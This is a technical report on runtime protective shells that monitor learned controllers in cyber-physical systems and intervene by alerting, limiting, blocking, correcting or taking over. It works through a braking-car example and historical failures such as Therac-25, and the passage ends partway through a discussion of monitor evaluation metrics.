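# Runtime protective shells for machine-learned controllers in cyber-physical systems: types of intervention and what each costs

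## What a protective shell is and where it sits in the control loop

A protective shell is extra hardware and software around a machine's controller that monitors the machine as it runs and intervenes when its behaviour becomes dangerous. The shell can alert a human operator; limit, block or correct the controller's commands; or hand the machine over to a simpler controller. The machines are cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft, pacemakers and chemical reactors, in which software reads sensors and drives actuators (motors, brakes, valves) that act on the physical world. Interest in shells has grown with the use of learned controllers, whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from training on data or from trial and error.

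Different fields have different names for a protective shell. Aerospace engineers tend to call it run-time assurance, control theorists a safety filter, and people who work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) a shield. The last two terms also have narrower meanings. In the strict sense, a safety filter changes a command as little as possible, and a shield checks each command against a formal safety rule. This report uses "protective shell" to cover all of these.

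### The control loop, with a car in it

Engineers call the system being controlled, such as a car or a refinery, the plant. Sensors measure the plant's state, the controller turns the measurements into a command, and actuators carry out the command. This changes the plant's state, and the sensors measure it again.

In a simple example, a car is travelling at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. Every 0.1 seconds, a learned controller reads v and d and commands an acceleration u between −8 m/s² (full braking) and +3 m/s² (full throttle). The car covers about 2 metres between commands.

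Had an engineer written the controller by hand, as a rule like "brake fully below 40 metres", anyone could check it with a little algebra. A learned controller is a function with perhaps millions of numbers in it, which training has adjusted until the outputs came out right on the examples. That usually gives good performance on average. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the average down as a generalisation error:

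$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \neq f(x)\}\; O_p(x)$$

Here N(x) is the network's output for the input x, f(x) is the right answer, the indicator **1** equals 1 when the two differ and 0 otherwise, and O_p(x) is the probability of meeting x in use. (The formula suits a network that sorts inputs into classes. For a braking command one would count an output as wrong when it misses by more than some tolerance.)

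A controller can have a tiny G and still be wrong on every input of some rare kind, because rare inputs have little weight in the sum. The weights O_p are also specific to a place and season, so a G calculated for a fleet of cars in Arizona would no longer apply if the fleet moved to Norway. Even with a low G, errors can be frequent because the loop runs so often. If one command in 10,000 were wrong, a loop issuing ten commands a second would produce a wrong one about every 17 minutes on average. Since successive inputs are much alike, the wrong commands would probably come in runs.

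### Why hazards survive testing and verification

More testing helps only up to a point. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the civil aviation threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so no manufacturer demonstrates such a rate by flying. For conventional systems, engineers instead argue largely from the design, by showing that the parts meet a specification.

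That kind of argument is hard to make for learned components, for reasons Bensalem and colleagues describe. Often there is no specification to check against, because people turn to learning when they cannot write down what the software should do. For a control task, developers translate the safety requirement into a reward signal, which is much less precise. Test coverage for ordinary software measures how many statements the tests have exercised. Similar measures work poorly for neural networks because a single neuron has no clear meaning in the way a variable does, so a test suite can score well on neuron coverage and reveal little about safety. Formal verification means proving a property for all inputs in some range. For a neural network, this is a nonlinear optimisation problem over a space with very many dimensions, and existing methods can handle only small networks or disturbances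 to a few inputs at a time. Connecting the network to a plant with nonlinear dynamics makes the problem harder still.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that information can also be lost or distorted each time it passes between components of a system. In a modern vehicle, it passes from sensors through neural perception to a model of the scene, then to a planner, then to the brakes. Very good benchmark results for a perception network therefore don't guarantee that the car will stop. The researchers conclude that all design-time work leaves a "residual assurance gap", and they want run-time mechanisms to close it.

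In *Cyber–Physical Systems* (2026), Frank Furrer, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Dresden, argues that every cyber-physical system, whether or not it uses machine learning, goes into service with vulnerabilities that nobody has dealt with, however careful its developers were. He calls this the "Impossibility Statement". Some vulnerabilities date from development (faulty tools, third-party software, poor training data), and others appear only in operation, such as failing sensors or attacks. The statement is more a generalisation from engineering experience than a theorem, but a manufacturer would find it hard to justify claiming an exception.

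Run-time protection is compatible with statistical guarantees, which bound how often a system fails. Bensalem and colleagues' research programme aims for such guarantees, though they also count online monitoring among the things a critical system needs. Hobbs and colleagues favour run-time assurance but say it is no substitute for having some confidence in the underlying controller.

### From guardian angels to protective shells

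Furrer credits Lance Eliot as "presumably" the first to present the idea of guarding a machine-learning system in this way. The source is Eliot's book *AI Guardian Angel Bots for Deep AI Trustworthiness* (2016). According to its catalogue description, the bots would "monitor and potentially guide" a system such as a self-driving car, and they would work for the consumer, who brings one along as a passenger for protection against the car. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, an opinion piece published in *Communications of the ACM* at about the same time, proposed "AI Guardians", including a monitor in a self-driving car that keeps the car from learning to speed by imitating human drivers. The piece also compares such guardians to a household circuit breaker, which is reliable and far cruder than the wiring and appliances it protects.

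The "presumably" is wise, because the mechanism was already in use on aircraft and the credit can only be for applying it to learning. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in the autumn of 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, some months before Eliot's book came out, in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet left above the ground. The unreliable controller here was human, but that made no difference to how the system worked.

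Furrer took up Eliot's idea in a 2023 article under the name "protective shell" and developed it in the 2026 tutorial. Both works are conceptual and supply a vocabulary and an architecture. The tutorial has two worked illustrations, one on collision avoidance for ships and one on intrusions into a military data bus, but Furrer states that neither is an experiment and that he created no new data. Evidence that shells work has to come from other sources, such as Auto GCAS or *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), in which Schirmer tested monitors for drones and their machine-learning components in real flights.

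### What counts as dangerous: the safe set

A shell needs a definition of danger that a computer can evaluate and that identifies danger before the harm happens. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which nothing bad is happening at the moment. The safe set is the smaller set of states from which the system can stay within the constraint set forever. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not yet hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer avoid hitting it.

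For the car at 20 m/s the safe set is easy to work out. Braking at 8 m/s² from speed v takes v/8 seconds, at an average speed of v/2, so the car needs

$$\frac{v}{8}\cdot\frac{v}{2} = \frac{v^2}{2\cdot 8} = \frac{v^2}{16}$$

metres to stop. At 20 m/s that is 25 metres, and the safe set is every combination of distance and speed with d ≥ v²/16. (The car in the illustration, at about 45 m/s, would need some 125 metres. It has 0.6.)

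Call the spare distance m = d − v²/16. While the car is moving, d shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate u, which gives

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -v\left(1 + \frac{u}{8}\right)$$

Under full braking, u = −8, the bracket is zero, so the spare distance does not change. A car that starts in the safe set and brakes fully therefore never leaves it. Control theorists call a set with this property forward invariant. Coasting reduces the spare distance by 2 metres per 0.1-second step, and full throttle reduces it by about 2.8 metres.

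Suppose the obstacle is 40 metres away, so the car has 15 metres to spare. If the learned controller commands full throttle, the car leaves the safe set after just over half a second, with 29 metres of clear road still ahead. Nothing much would seem wrong to a passenger yet. If the car is instead exactly on the boundary, at 25 metres, and coasts for a single step before the brakes come on, it hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s, roughly 20 km/h.

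No larger safe set exists for this car, because no available command brakes harder than −8 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues call the largest achievable safe set the viability kernel. It is usually harder to find than in this example. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the computation required by reachability analysis, the classical method, grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. With 100 grid points for each quantity, distance and speed make 10,000 combinations, while six quantities make a trillion. Designers therefore often settle for a smaller set that they can prove safe, which makes the shell intervene in some states where it doesn't need to.

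Any guarantee built on such a set depends on two conditions. First, the system has to start inside the set, as *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) states explicitly. If the shell activates when the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 20 metres from the obstacle, it can only reduce the severity of the crash. Second, the model has to be right. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s² of braking, a car at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop, so at 30 metres it satisfies d ≥ v²/16 but still hits the obstacle.

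### Monitor, analyse, plan, execute

Furrer borrows a scheme for the inside of the shell from autonomic computing, the branch of computer science that deals with self-managing systems. Its four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) share a store of knowledge, hence the abbreviation MAPE-K. The knowledge includes whatever the developers have recorded about proper behaviour, such as specifications, models and limits.

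In the car, the monitoring step collects the distance, the speed and the learned controller's latest command, cleans up the readings and combines them. Analysis compares the result with the knowledge, which here contains the formula d ≥ v²/16, and classifies the situation as acceptable or not. If it is not, planning selects a response, such as full braking, and execution turns the response into a signal to the brakes. This must all happen within the 0.1 seconds of one control step, because the distance can shrink by 2 metres or more with each step the shell misses.

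Most other authors use "monitor" for the part that both collects the data and decides whether to intervene. In Furrer's scheme, that decision is part of the analysis.

Furrer points out that developers have to define and implement every possible intervention before the system goes into service, so the planning step can only choose from a fixed set. He calls intervention the riskiest phase of the whole cycle. For both analysis and planning, he wants the shell to use trained models as well as programmed rules, in the hope of catching hazards that nobody listed in advance. Zheng and colleagues are more cautious, and their monitor checks conditions that come from verification and testing. They explicitly distinguish it from a standalone anomaly detector. One reason for caution is that a trained model inside the shell has the same weakness on unfamiliar inputs as the controller it guards.

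### Three places to act

A shell can act on the values that come from the sensors, on the controller itself, or on the commands that go to the actuators. (Furrer also mentions a more exotic option, changing the surroundings, for example by turning nearby traffic lights red after an accident.)

If a car is approaching a stationary obstacle and the distance reading jumps from 40 to 90 metres in one step, the reading must be wrong. The shell can discard it and pass on 38 metres, the distance calculated from the last good reading and the car's speed. This protects a sound controller from bad data, but it does not stop a faulty controller from accelerating when it receives the 38-metre value.

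Acting on the controller means switching off, changing or overriding some of its functions. Furrer's examples include a car limited to 80 km/h after its antiskid control fails. Such measures can be precise, but the more they depend on the controller's internals, the more of them engineers have to revisit after each retraining.

A shell at the actuators needs no information about the controller's internals. Hobbs and colleagues describe their run-time assurance block, which sits between controller and plant, as a function that takes the state x and the desired command u_des and returns u_act, the command sent to the plant. The function has to keep the system safe and, within that constraint, should keep u_act as close to u_des as possible. In the car, with 25 metres left, u_des might be +3 and u_act would be −8. With 200 metres left, both would be +3. Because the function treats the controller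 as a black box, the proof that the function works does not get harder as the controller grows, and engineers need not repeat it when they install a new version. This is the main attraction for learned controllers, which change often and which nobody can fully verify. Zheng and colleagues describe it as a separation of capability from authority, because the learned controller proposes commands but they reach the brakes only while the safety conditions hold.

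The shell can treat the controller as a black box, but it still needs an accurate state x. If the shell and the learned controller read the same faulty radar, and it reports 90 metres when the true distance is 25, both will treat full throttle as acceptable. This is a reason to give the shell its own sensors, or at least to have it check the ones it shares.

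## Classifying interventions: protective or corrective, specific or universal

At any of these three places, a shell can block something harmful, which is a protective intervention, or supply its own action, which is a corrective one. Engineers also care how much of an intervention they could reuse on another machine, which is the distinction between specific and universal. Neither distinction seems to have a standard definition (engineers often call any response to an alarm a "corrective action", even a plain shutdown), so the definitions here are working ones.

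### Protective and corrective

A protective intervention keeps a harmful command or value from taking effect, while a corrective intervention supplies a new action to bring the system back to safe behaviour. In practice, an intervention is protective if the shell only takes something away from what the learned controller commanded, and corrective if it adds something. Reducing a car's throttle from +3 to +1, or cutting it to zero, is therefore protective. Braking when the controller has commanded throttle is corrective because it adds an action.

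*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a robot that is about to move into a restricted area while holding a mug. Withholding permission for the movement is protective. One possible next step is to find support for the mug, which is corrective and takes more knowledge because the system has to identify a suitable surface and a feasible way to reach it. Before the robot tries anything else, the system also has to check that the area is clear, that the load is stable and what remains of the original task. The survey itself classifies interventions slightly differently. It groups modifying a command with withholding it under "action filtering", and treats recovery and human takeover separately.

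Replacing a sensor reading counts as protective, though less obviously. When the shell replaces a false reading of 90 metres with a calculated 38 metres, it supplies a new value, but the learned controller still chooses the action.

### Specific and universal

A specific intervention is built for a known hazard of one system, while a universal one works on many systems and needs little more than new parameters for each. *Cyber–Physical Systems* similarly divides safety measures in general into generic mechanisms that suit any system, such as a strict development process, and practices for particular systems, such as a firewall around an internet bank.

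In practice, the distinction between specific and universal interventions is a matter of degree. Most interventions carry over to another plant only in part, so it is useful to ask what an engineer would have to redo. The car's rule d ≥ v²/16 also works for a lorry that can brake at only 5 m/s², once the engineer replaces the 16 with a 10. For a drone, which moves in three dimensions and has no brakes, the engineer would have to work out a new safe set from a new model.

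The table applies the five interventions to the running example. The car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 25 metres from the obstacle, which puts it exactly on the boundary of the safe set. The learned controller commands full throttle (+3).

| Intervention | Command that reaches the car | Protective or corrective | Universal part | Specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerting | +3, until a person acts | Neither by itself | Alarm and display | Threshold, and what the person should do |
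| Limiting | +1, if the cap is +1 | Protective | Cap or rate limit | Its value |
| Blocking | 0, if the default is to coast | Protective; corrective if the shell adds a new action | Gate that refuses commands | Rule for what counts as unsafe |
| Correcting | −8 | Corrective | Method of finding the smallest change | Model of the plant, and its safe set |
| Taking over | −8 until the car stops | Corrective | Switch between controllers | Backup controller |

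When the obstacle is 25 metres away, only correcting and taking over are certain to save the car, because only immediate full braking keeps it in the safe set. At 40 metres, limiting and blocking at least gain some time. The car uses up the 15 spare metres in 0.52 seconds at full throttle, 0.66 seconds with a cap of +1, and 0.75 seconds when coasting. The cap and coasting therefore give the learned controller one or two more control steps in which it might start to brake.

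Correcting and taking over both send −8 here, but a correction changes only one command before the shell checks the next afresh, while a backup controller stays in control until something hands control back. When there is distance to spare, a correction might only reduce the throttle, much like a limit, but engineers fix a limit in advance, whereas the shell calculates a correction from the current state.

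The table includes alerting because shells do it, but an alert prevents nothing by itself. *Monitoring and Intervention* (2017), a formal account of monitoring in general, limits monitoring to collecting, evaluating and recording data, so a monitor outputs only records. Intervention begins when a record goes to a separate system that can respond. With an alert, that system is a person, and the car keeps accelerating until the person acts.

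### Stops and rate limits

An emergency stop is less universal than it seems, because almost every machine has some way of stopping but not every machine is safe when stopped. *Cyber–Physical Systems* gives the emergency stop of a train as one example of forcing a system into a safe state. A stationary train is usually safe, but an aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so Auto GCAS levels the wings and pulls up instead.

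*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) includes a test in which a robot arm has to put a wine bottle on a rack. A neural network controls the arm, turning camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers introduced a fault, a 180-degree rotation, and when their monitor raised its alarm, the robot set its motion command to zero and locked its joint brakes. This response would suit many other tasks, but it depends on the robot being safe when frozen, and a two-legged robot that locked its joints in mid-stride would fall over.

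The stop also leaves the bottle off the rack, and the researchers concede that stopping can disrupt runs that would have gone normally. To fix the underlying problem, they retrained the system. In another test system, they retrained both the controller and the barrier (the learned function that marks off the safe states), and the share of unsafe trajectories fell from 42.88% to 0.04%. Retraining changes the controller for later runs, so it is not an intervention in the sense used here.

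Stops can also be either protective or corrective. Switching off a radiation beam only removes something, so it is protective. Stopping a train is corrective, though crude, because it means applying brakes that the controller had not applied.

A rate limit restricts how much a command can change from one control step to the next. The mechanism is a few lines of code that would run on nearly any machine, and it is useful against a single wild command. If the car is coasting and the limit is 1 m/s² per step, one mistaken command of +3 reaches the engine as +1. But the same limit also slows down braking. From coasting, the car needs eight steps to reach −8, and the spare distance shrinks during the first seven of them. At 20 m/s the loss adds up to about 6.8 metres, so the car needs almost 32 metres to stop instead of 25. With a limit of 4 m/s² per step the loss is only 1 metre, but the limit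 no longer catches the mistaken +3. No one could choose between these values without knowing how fast the car travels, how hard it brakes and which faults to expect. (A designer could also limit only increases in throttle and leave braking alone, which again takes knowledge of the car.)

### Seven past failures

A thesis at the Technical University of Dresden designed a specific protective shell for each of seven systems that had failed or come under attack: the Boeing 737 MAX, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, the centrifuges that the Stuxnet malware attacked, Toyota's electronic throttle control, a Jeep Cherokee that hackers broke into, the Ukrainian power grid and the engine control of the Airbus A400M. For each system, the thesis identified the vulnerabilities behind the failure and assessed how the shell would have performed in the same scenario.

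Comparing the seven shells produced categories of countermeasure and a generic core. The resulting architecture combines the MAPE-K loop with cooperation between the shell and human operators, a catalogue of plug-ins, and anomaly detection by models that people can inspect, such as decision trees. The catalogue fits the pattern in the table, in which a universal frame surrounds parts that engineers choose for each system.

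### Therac-25 as a worked example

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine built by the Canadian manufacturer AECL. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and each mode needed different accessories in the path of the beam. A turntable moved these accessories into place and had a third position, with no beam, for lining up the patient. Proper operation depended heavily on the turntable's position, which three microswitches reported to the computer as a 3-bit signal (section "Turntable Positioning").

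The machine already had two protective interventions, both general-purpose shutdowns. *The Operator Interface*, another part of the same investigation, describes them. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", the operator could press the P key to continue with the same settings, up to five times before the machine forced a reset. The error messages were cryptic.

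A teaching case from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes a treatment in Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July 1985. Five seconds in, the machine shut down with the message HTILT, and the display read NO DOSE and TREATMENT PAUSE. The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was standard procedure and had become a habit among operators. The machine had detected an error, displayed a message and stopped, but this did not protect the patient because the message was misleading and a single keystroke undid the stop.

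In February 1987, AECL announced changes to the Therac-25. One was a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner call it an independent safety mechanism against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. Another was a potentiometer that gives a separate reading of the turntable's position, which several groups had recommended after the Hamilton accident. According to BTW Media, the final plan also changed treatment pauses to treatment suspends.

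All of these are protective. The turntable interlock is also highly specific, since it lets the beam come on only if the accessories in its path match the chosen mode. The single-pulse circuit is specific to one hazard, too much radiation, but it works for many causes of that hazard and needs no information about which line of code went wrong. This is encouraging for learned controllers, because engineers can often list the ways the plant could hurt someone but not the ways the network could fail.

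A corrective intervention would have had to do something like turn the turntable to the right position and resume the treatment. There was no need for that, because switching off the beam removes the danger of further radiation. The car has no equivalent, since cutting the throttle at 20 m/s leaves it travelling at 20 m/s. (The circuit cannot take back the pulse that triggers it, so it limits the harm and does not remove it altogether.)

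The manufacturer, AECL, had documented the hazard before the changes. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes AECL's fault-tree analysis, which started from hazards, including "high dose per pulse", and worked back to the combinations of faults that could cause them. In a related analysis, AECL did not count on software to contain a fault that software had started. That is a good argument for protection outside the software, which the single-pulse circuit provides.

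### How much the seven cases can show

The thesis concludes that protective shells substantially improve safety and security, and also describes new vulnerabilities that a shell can introduce. These are retrospective judgements rather than results of trials. A designer who knows how a system failed will almost inevitably design a shell that would have caught the failure. Replaying an accident also does not show how often the shell would have interrupted normal operation. None of the seven systems had a learned controller, so applying the results to learned controllers requires a further inference.

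The judgements are also only as reliable as the accounts of what went wrong. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, points out that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so information about the software's development is partial. In the Toyota case, even the basic cause is disputed. Embedded Artistry's *Historical Software Accidents and Errors* reports that Toyota and the US Department of Transportation historically blamed driver error or pedals stuck because of floor mats, while the consultancy Barr Group found bugs in the throttle software that could cause unintended acceleration.

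Suppose a shell cuts the throttle whenever the driver presses the brake. This works if a floor mat is holding the accelerator down. It also works if the software is at fault, provided the shell runs separately from that software. But if the driver mistakes the accelerator for the brake, the shell never acts. Anyone assessing the shell therefore has to assume one of these causes first.

During the Stuxnet attack, the centrifuges spun out of control while the operators' screens showed normal values, as Embedded Artistry describes. An alert based on those values would not have gone off. A hardware speed limiter with its own sensor might have helped. The limiter could be fitted to any rotating machine, but someone would have to set the right speed for these centrifuges.

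### Cheap and blunt, or precise and demanding

Universal interventions are likely to be easy to reuse but blunt, while specific ones are likely to be precise but dependent on a good model of the hazard. For the car, a blunt rule might be "brake fully whenever an obstacle is within 100 metres", which needs a distance sensor and one threshold. At 20 m/s, this rule stops the car 75 metres short of the obstacle, and in a car park it would make parking impossible. Above 40 m/s (144 km/h), the rule is unsafe because the car needs more than 100 metres to stop.

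The precise rule, to brake when d falls to v²/16, works at any speed if the sensor's range is long enough, and it never brakes earlier than necessary. But it assumes the car can brake at 8 m/s². On the wet road from the earlier example (5 m/s²), a car that starts braking at 25 metres hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. The blunt rule would have stopped the same car with 60 metres to spare, so a blunt rule can be useful where the model is doubtful. A designer could also write 5 m/s² into the precise rule, but the car would then brake 15 metres too early whenever the road is dry.

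Work on formal methods faces the same trade-off. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that use a model of the world to block actions. The model allows formal safety guarantees, but the approach does not scale as well as learning. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) argues for accepting that kind of work in safety-critical systems that operate in open environments.

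Reuse also has a less obvious drawback. Furrer warns that a shell adds complexity and gives attackers more to target. A flaw in a universal intervention would be present in every machine that uses it. But a widely used component gets more testing than one built for a single plant. *Physical AI* recommends testing safeguards both individually and together, since one shared failure can compromise several of them.

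## How the monitor decides when to intervene

At each check, the monitor tests a condition, called a trigger, and intervenes if it holds. A miss is a hazard that doesn't set off the trigger, and a false alarm is an intervention when the learned controller would have stayed safe without one. Triggers differ mainly in the information they need, which also largely determines which hazards they miss.

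### Range, rate and consistency checks

The simplest triggers compare a reading with fixed limits. Schwenger (2020), in *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives examples from aircraft. The altitude must not be negative, the barometer must deliver between 9 and 11 readings a second, and the altitudes from the sonic altimeter and the air pressure must roughly agree.

In the car, a range check might reject any distance outside 0 to 200 metres. A rate check might reject any change of more than 5 metres in one 0.1-second step, which would mean closing at 50 m/s. The rate check catches a jump from 40 to 90 metres. Neither check catches a plausible error. If the radar reads 10% too far, every reading as the car approaches the obstacle passes both checks, but the true distance is 22.7 metres when the reading is 25. A car that starts braking at that reading hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. A comparison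 with a second sensor would catch the error if the tolerance were tight enough and the second sensor didn't have the same fault.

A check can also miss a violation because of when it runs. Schwenger's monitor counts the barometer's readings once a second. If 3 readings arrive in the first half of one second and 7 in the other half, and the next second brings 7 and then 3, both counts are 10, although 14 readings arrived in the one-second span between the two midpoints. To catch this, the monitor would have to store the arrival time of every recent reading, and the number of readings isn't known in advance. Schwenger's rule language, RTLola, does not allow rules that need such storage, so its monitors cannot run out of memory in flight.

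### Temporal-logic rules

Some hazards only show up over several steps. Temporal logic can express them because it adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as □ ("at every step from now on") and ○ ("at the next step"). Let *near* mean that the car has less than 10 metres of spare distance, and let *brake* mean that the controller commands a negative acceleration. The rule "whenever the car is near, the controller brakes at once or within two steps" becomes

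$$\square\,\big(\text{near} \rightarrow (\text{brake} \,\lor\, \bigcirc\,\text{brake} \,\lor\, \bigcirc\bigcirc\,\text{brake})\big)$$

Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use monitors that give one of three verdicts on such a rule. The verdict is "false" once no possible continuation could satisfy the rule, "true" once every continuation would satisfy it, and "inconclusive" the rest of the time. Here is the rule applied to a car that coasts at 20 m/s from 38 metres, with a controller that never brakes:

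| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Spare distance (m) | near | brake | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 38 | 13 | no | no | inconclusive |
| 0.1 | 36 | 11 | no | no | inconclusive |
| 0.2 | 34 | 9 | yes | no | inconclusive |
| 0.3 | 32 | 7 | yes | no | inconclusive |
| 0.4 | 30 | 5 | yes | no | false |

At 0.2 seconds the car becomes near, so the controller has until 0.4 seconds to brake. It doesn't brake, so the verdict turns false with 5 metres to spare. The verdict stays false whatever happens next, so someone has to restart the monitor after the intervention. The verdict can never become true under this rule, because the controller could always break the rule later.

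The monitor needs very little information about the car, but someone must anticipate the hazard and specify it correctly. This rule does not guarantee safety, because a controller that brakes at only 1 m/s² satisfies it even though the car loses about 1.75 metres of spare distance per step and soon leaves the safe set.

A monitor can also reach its verdict too late, even when its rule is correct. With the rule "never come within 1 metre of the obstacle", the verdict at 24 metres is still inconclusive, although the car has already left the safe set. Abate and colleagues point out this problem for physical systems in general. Their solution is to use a model of the plant to simulate the controller's planned commands several steps ahead, so that the monitor can evaluate the simulated steps before the car takes them.

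### Predicting whether the state will leave the safe set

For the car, the monitor only needs to predict one step ahead, because full braking preserves whatever spare distance is left. It uses the distance, the speed and the proposed command to calculate the spare distance after that step, and intervenes if the result is negative. With 2.5 metres to spare, full throttle (which uses up 2.8 metres per step) triggers an intervention, but coasting (2 metres per step) does not.

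This kind of trigger works for any bad command, whatever caused it, but it needs a model of the plant, a safe set and a correct state, and an error in any of these can make it miss a bad command. The state is a particular concern when it comes from a neural network. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that traditional safety monitors often rely on the state estimate without checking it. If the network overlooks a pedestrian, there is no distance d to put into the formula. A laser scanner would still detect an object but could not tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and Ferreira and colleagues consider a car that stops for every object it senses too conservative to be useful.

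### Unfamiliar inputs and anomalies

Another group of monitors therefore checks whether the network's output is likely to be right. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, and built one of each for a network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft.

An operating-domain monitor checks whether the system is working under the conditions it was designed for. In the runway example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a roll of no more than 10 degrees and similar limits on its other angles. The monitor needs a written specification and usually extra sensors, but its rules are simple enough for engineers to verify. It misses anything that goes wrong while these conditions hold. Adding fog, blur or noise to the images did not change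 the position data, so the monitor could not detect the problem.

An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training data. Dario and colleagues measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and quantity of edges, and flagged the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training set. An overturned truck in ordinary daylight could easily pass such a test. The test also flags some ordinary images by design. If each of the four ranges excludes 1% of ordinary images, the monitor flags between 1% and 4% of them, which at ten images a second is at least one false alarm every ten seconds on average.

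An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the network's internal values or output for signs of an error. For the runway network, the researchers recorded the values in a late layer whenever a detection was correct, enclosed them in a set of boxes, and flagged new values that fell outside the boxes. This method requires access to the network and labelled examples, and engineers have to rebuild the boxes after retraining. It misses errors when the network's internal values resemble those of correct detections.

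Only the last type is designed to detect errors directly. As Ferreira and colleagues stress, a model can handle unfamiliar inputs safely and still fail on familiar ones. For example, a pedestrian detector trained in summer might recognize people in winter coats but miss someone in a T-shirt.

### The time budget

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. The car's last safe moment is when its spare distance reaches zero, and everything the shell does has to fit in before then:

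$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{actuate}} < t_{\text{left}}$$

A hazard can arise just after a check, so a monitor that checks ten times a second can take up to 0.1 seconds to detect it. If the decision takes another 0.05 seconds and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to reach full force, the total delay is 0.35 seconds. In that time, a car at full throttle uses up 9.9 metres of spare distance, so the monitor has to trigger at about 35 metres instead of the 25 metres given by the formula for an ideal car. If the controller starts to accelerate at 40 metres, 0.52 seconds are left, which is 0.17 seconds more than the shell needs.

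The last safe moment is harder to find in most other systems. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) looked for it in simulated robot arms controlled by neural networks from camera images and written instructions. They saved the state at regular points in each run, restored it, and tried again from there, 128,340 times in all. They counted a state as recoverable if they estimated at least a 50% chance of completing the task from it. For one network, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a state that was recoverable by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when a scripted recovery (freeze, sometimes release the object, pull back) was also available, so the last safe moment depends on the intervention as well as the state.

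In those 14 runs, the last recoverable state came at a median of step 44 out of 220. In failed runs, a monitor that triggered when the arm stopped making progress raised its alarms at step 133 on average. Poor monitoring is only part of the explanation, since alarms at random times also came too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures. In many runs, recovery became impossible early, well before any visible sign of failure, such as a dropped object.

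### How often to check

Malik (2026), in *CIPS*, calculates the longest interval that a system can safely leave between checks. (The work is a single-author preprint with results from simulations only.) If a safety margin can shrink by at most L metres per second and checks are Δt seconds apart, then a system with a margin of at least LΔt at one check is still safe at the next. In Malik's example, one car follows another and the gap must not fall below 3.0 metres. The gap can shrink by up to 8.5 m/s and the checks are 0.30 seconds apart, so the threshold is

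$$3.0 + 8.5 \times 0.30 = 5.55 \text{ metres}$$

The radio message that makes the following car brake takes a further 0.10 seconds to arrive. Malik's rule sends it 0.10 seconds before the gap is due to cross the threshold, so the monitor must forecast the crossing. A monitor that only compares the present gap with a threshold would have to include the delay in the margin, which in the worst case would be 3.0 + 8.5 × 0.40 = 6.4 metres.

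Over 100 simulated seconds, Malik's method used 15 messages, a fixed threshold of 6.20 metres used 25, and sending at a constant high rate used 2,127. The gap never fell below the 3.0-metre limit with any of the three, but its smallest value was 1.41 metres above the limit with Malik's method and 4.50 metres above it with constant messages. Malik's method therefore saves messages by allowing a smaller safety margin, which is fine as long as the figure of 8.5 m/s is right.

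For the car with the obstacle, checking every 0.3 seconds instead of every 0.1 would raise the total delay to 0.55 seconds. The distance used up in that time would rise from 9.9 to 15.7 metres, so the monitor would have to trigger at almost 41 metres, and in the worst case an obstacle that first appears at 40 metres would be too close. With 200 metres of clear road, the car would take 4.7 seconds to use up the spare distance even at full throttle. The monitor could then skip more than 40 checks to save processor time, but only if nothing else can enter the road in the meantime, which is a bad assumption on a public road.

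### Safety gained, hazard remaining, availability lost

A monitor that triggers constantly would miss nothing and the car would never get anywhere, so a count of misses alone says little about its value. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three quantities. Let S be a score for how safe the events after an input turn out to be, and M a score for how well the system does its job. The subscript f stands for the learned component alone, f+m for the component with its monitor, and f* for a perfect component. Averaged over all inputs,

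$$\text{Safety Gain} = \overline{S_{f+m} - S_f}$$

$$\text{Residual Hazard} = \overline{S_{f^*} - S_{f+m}}$$

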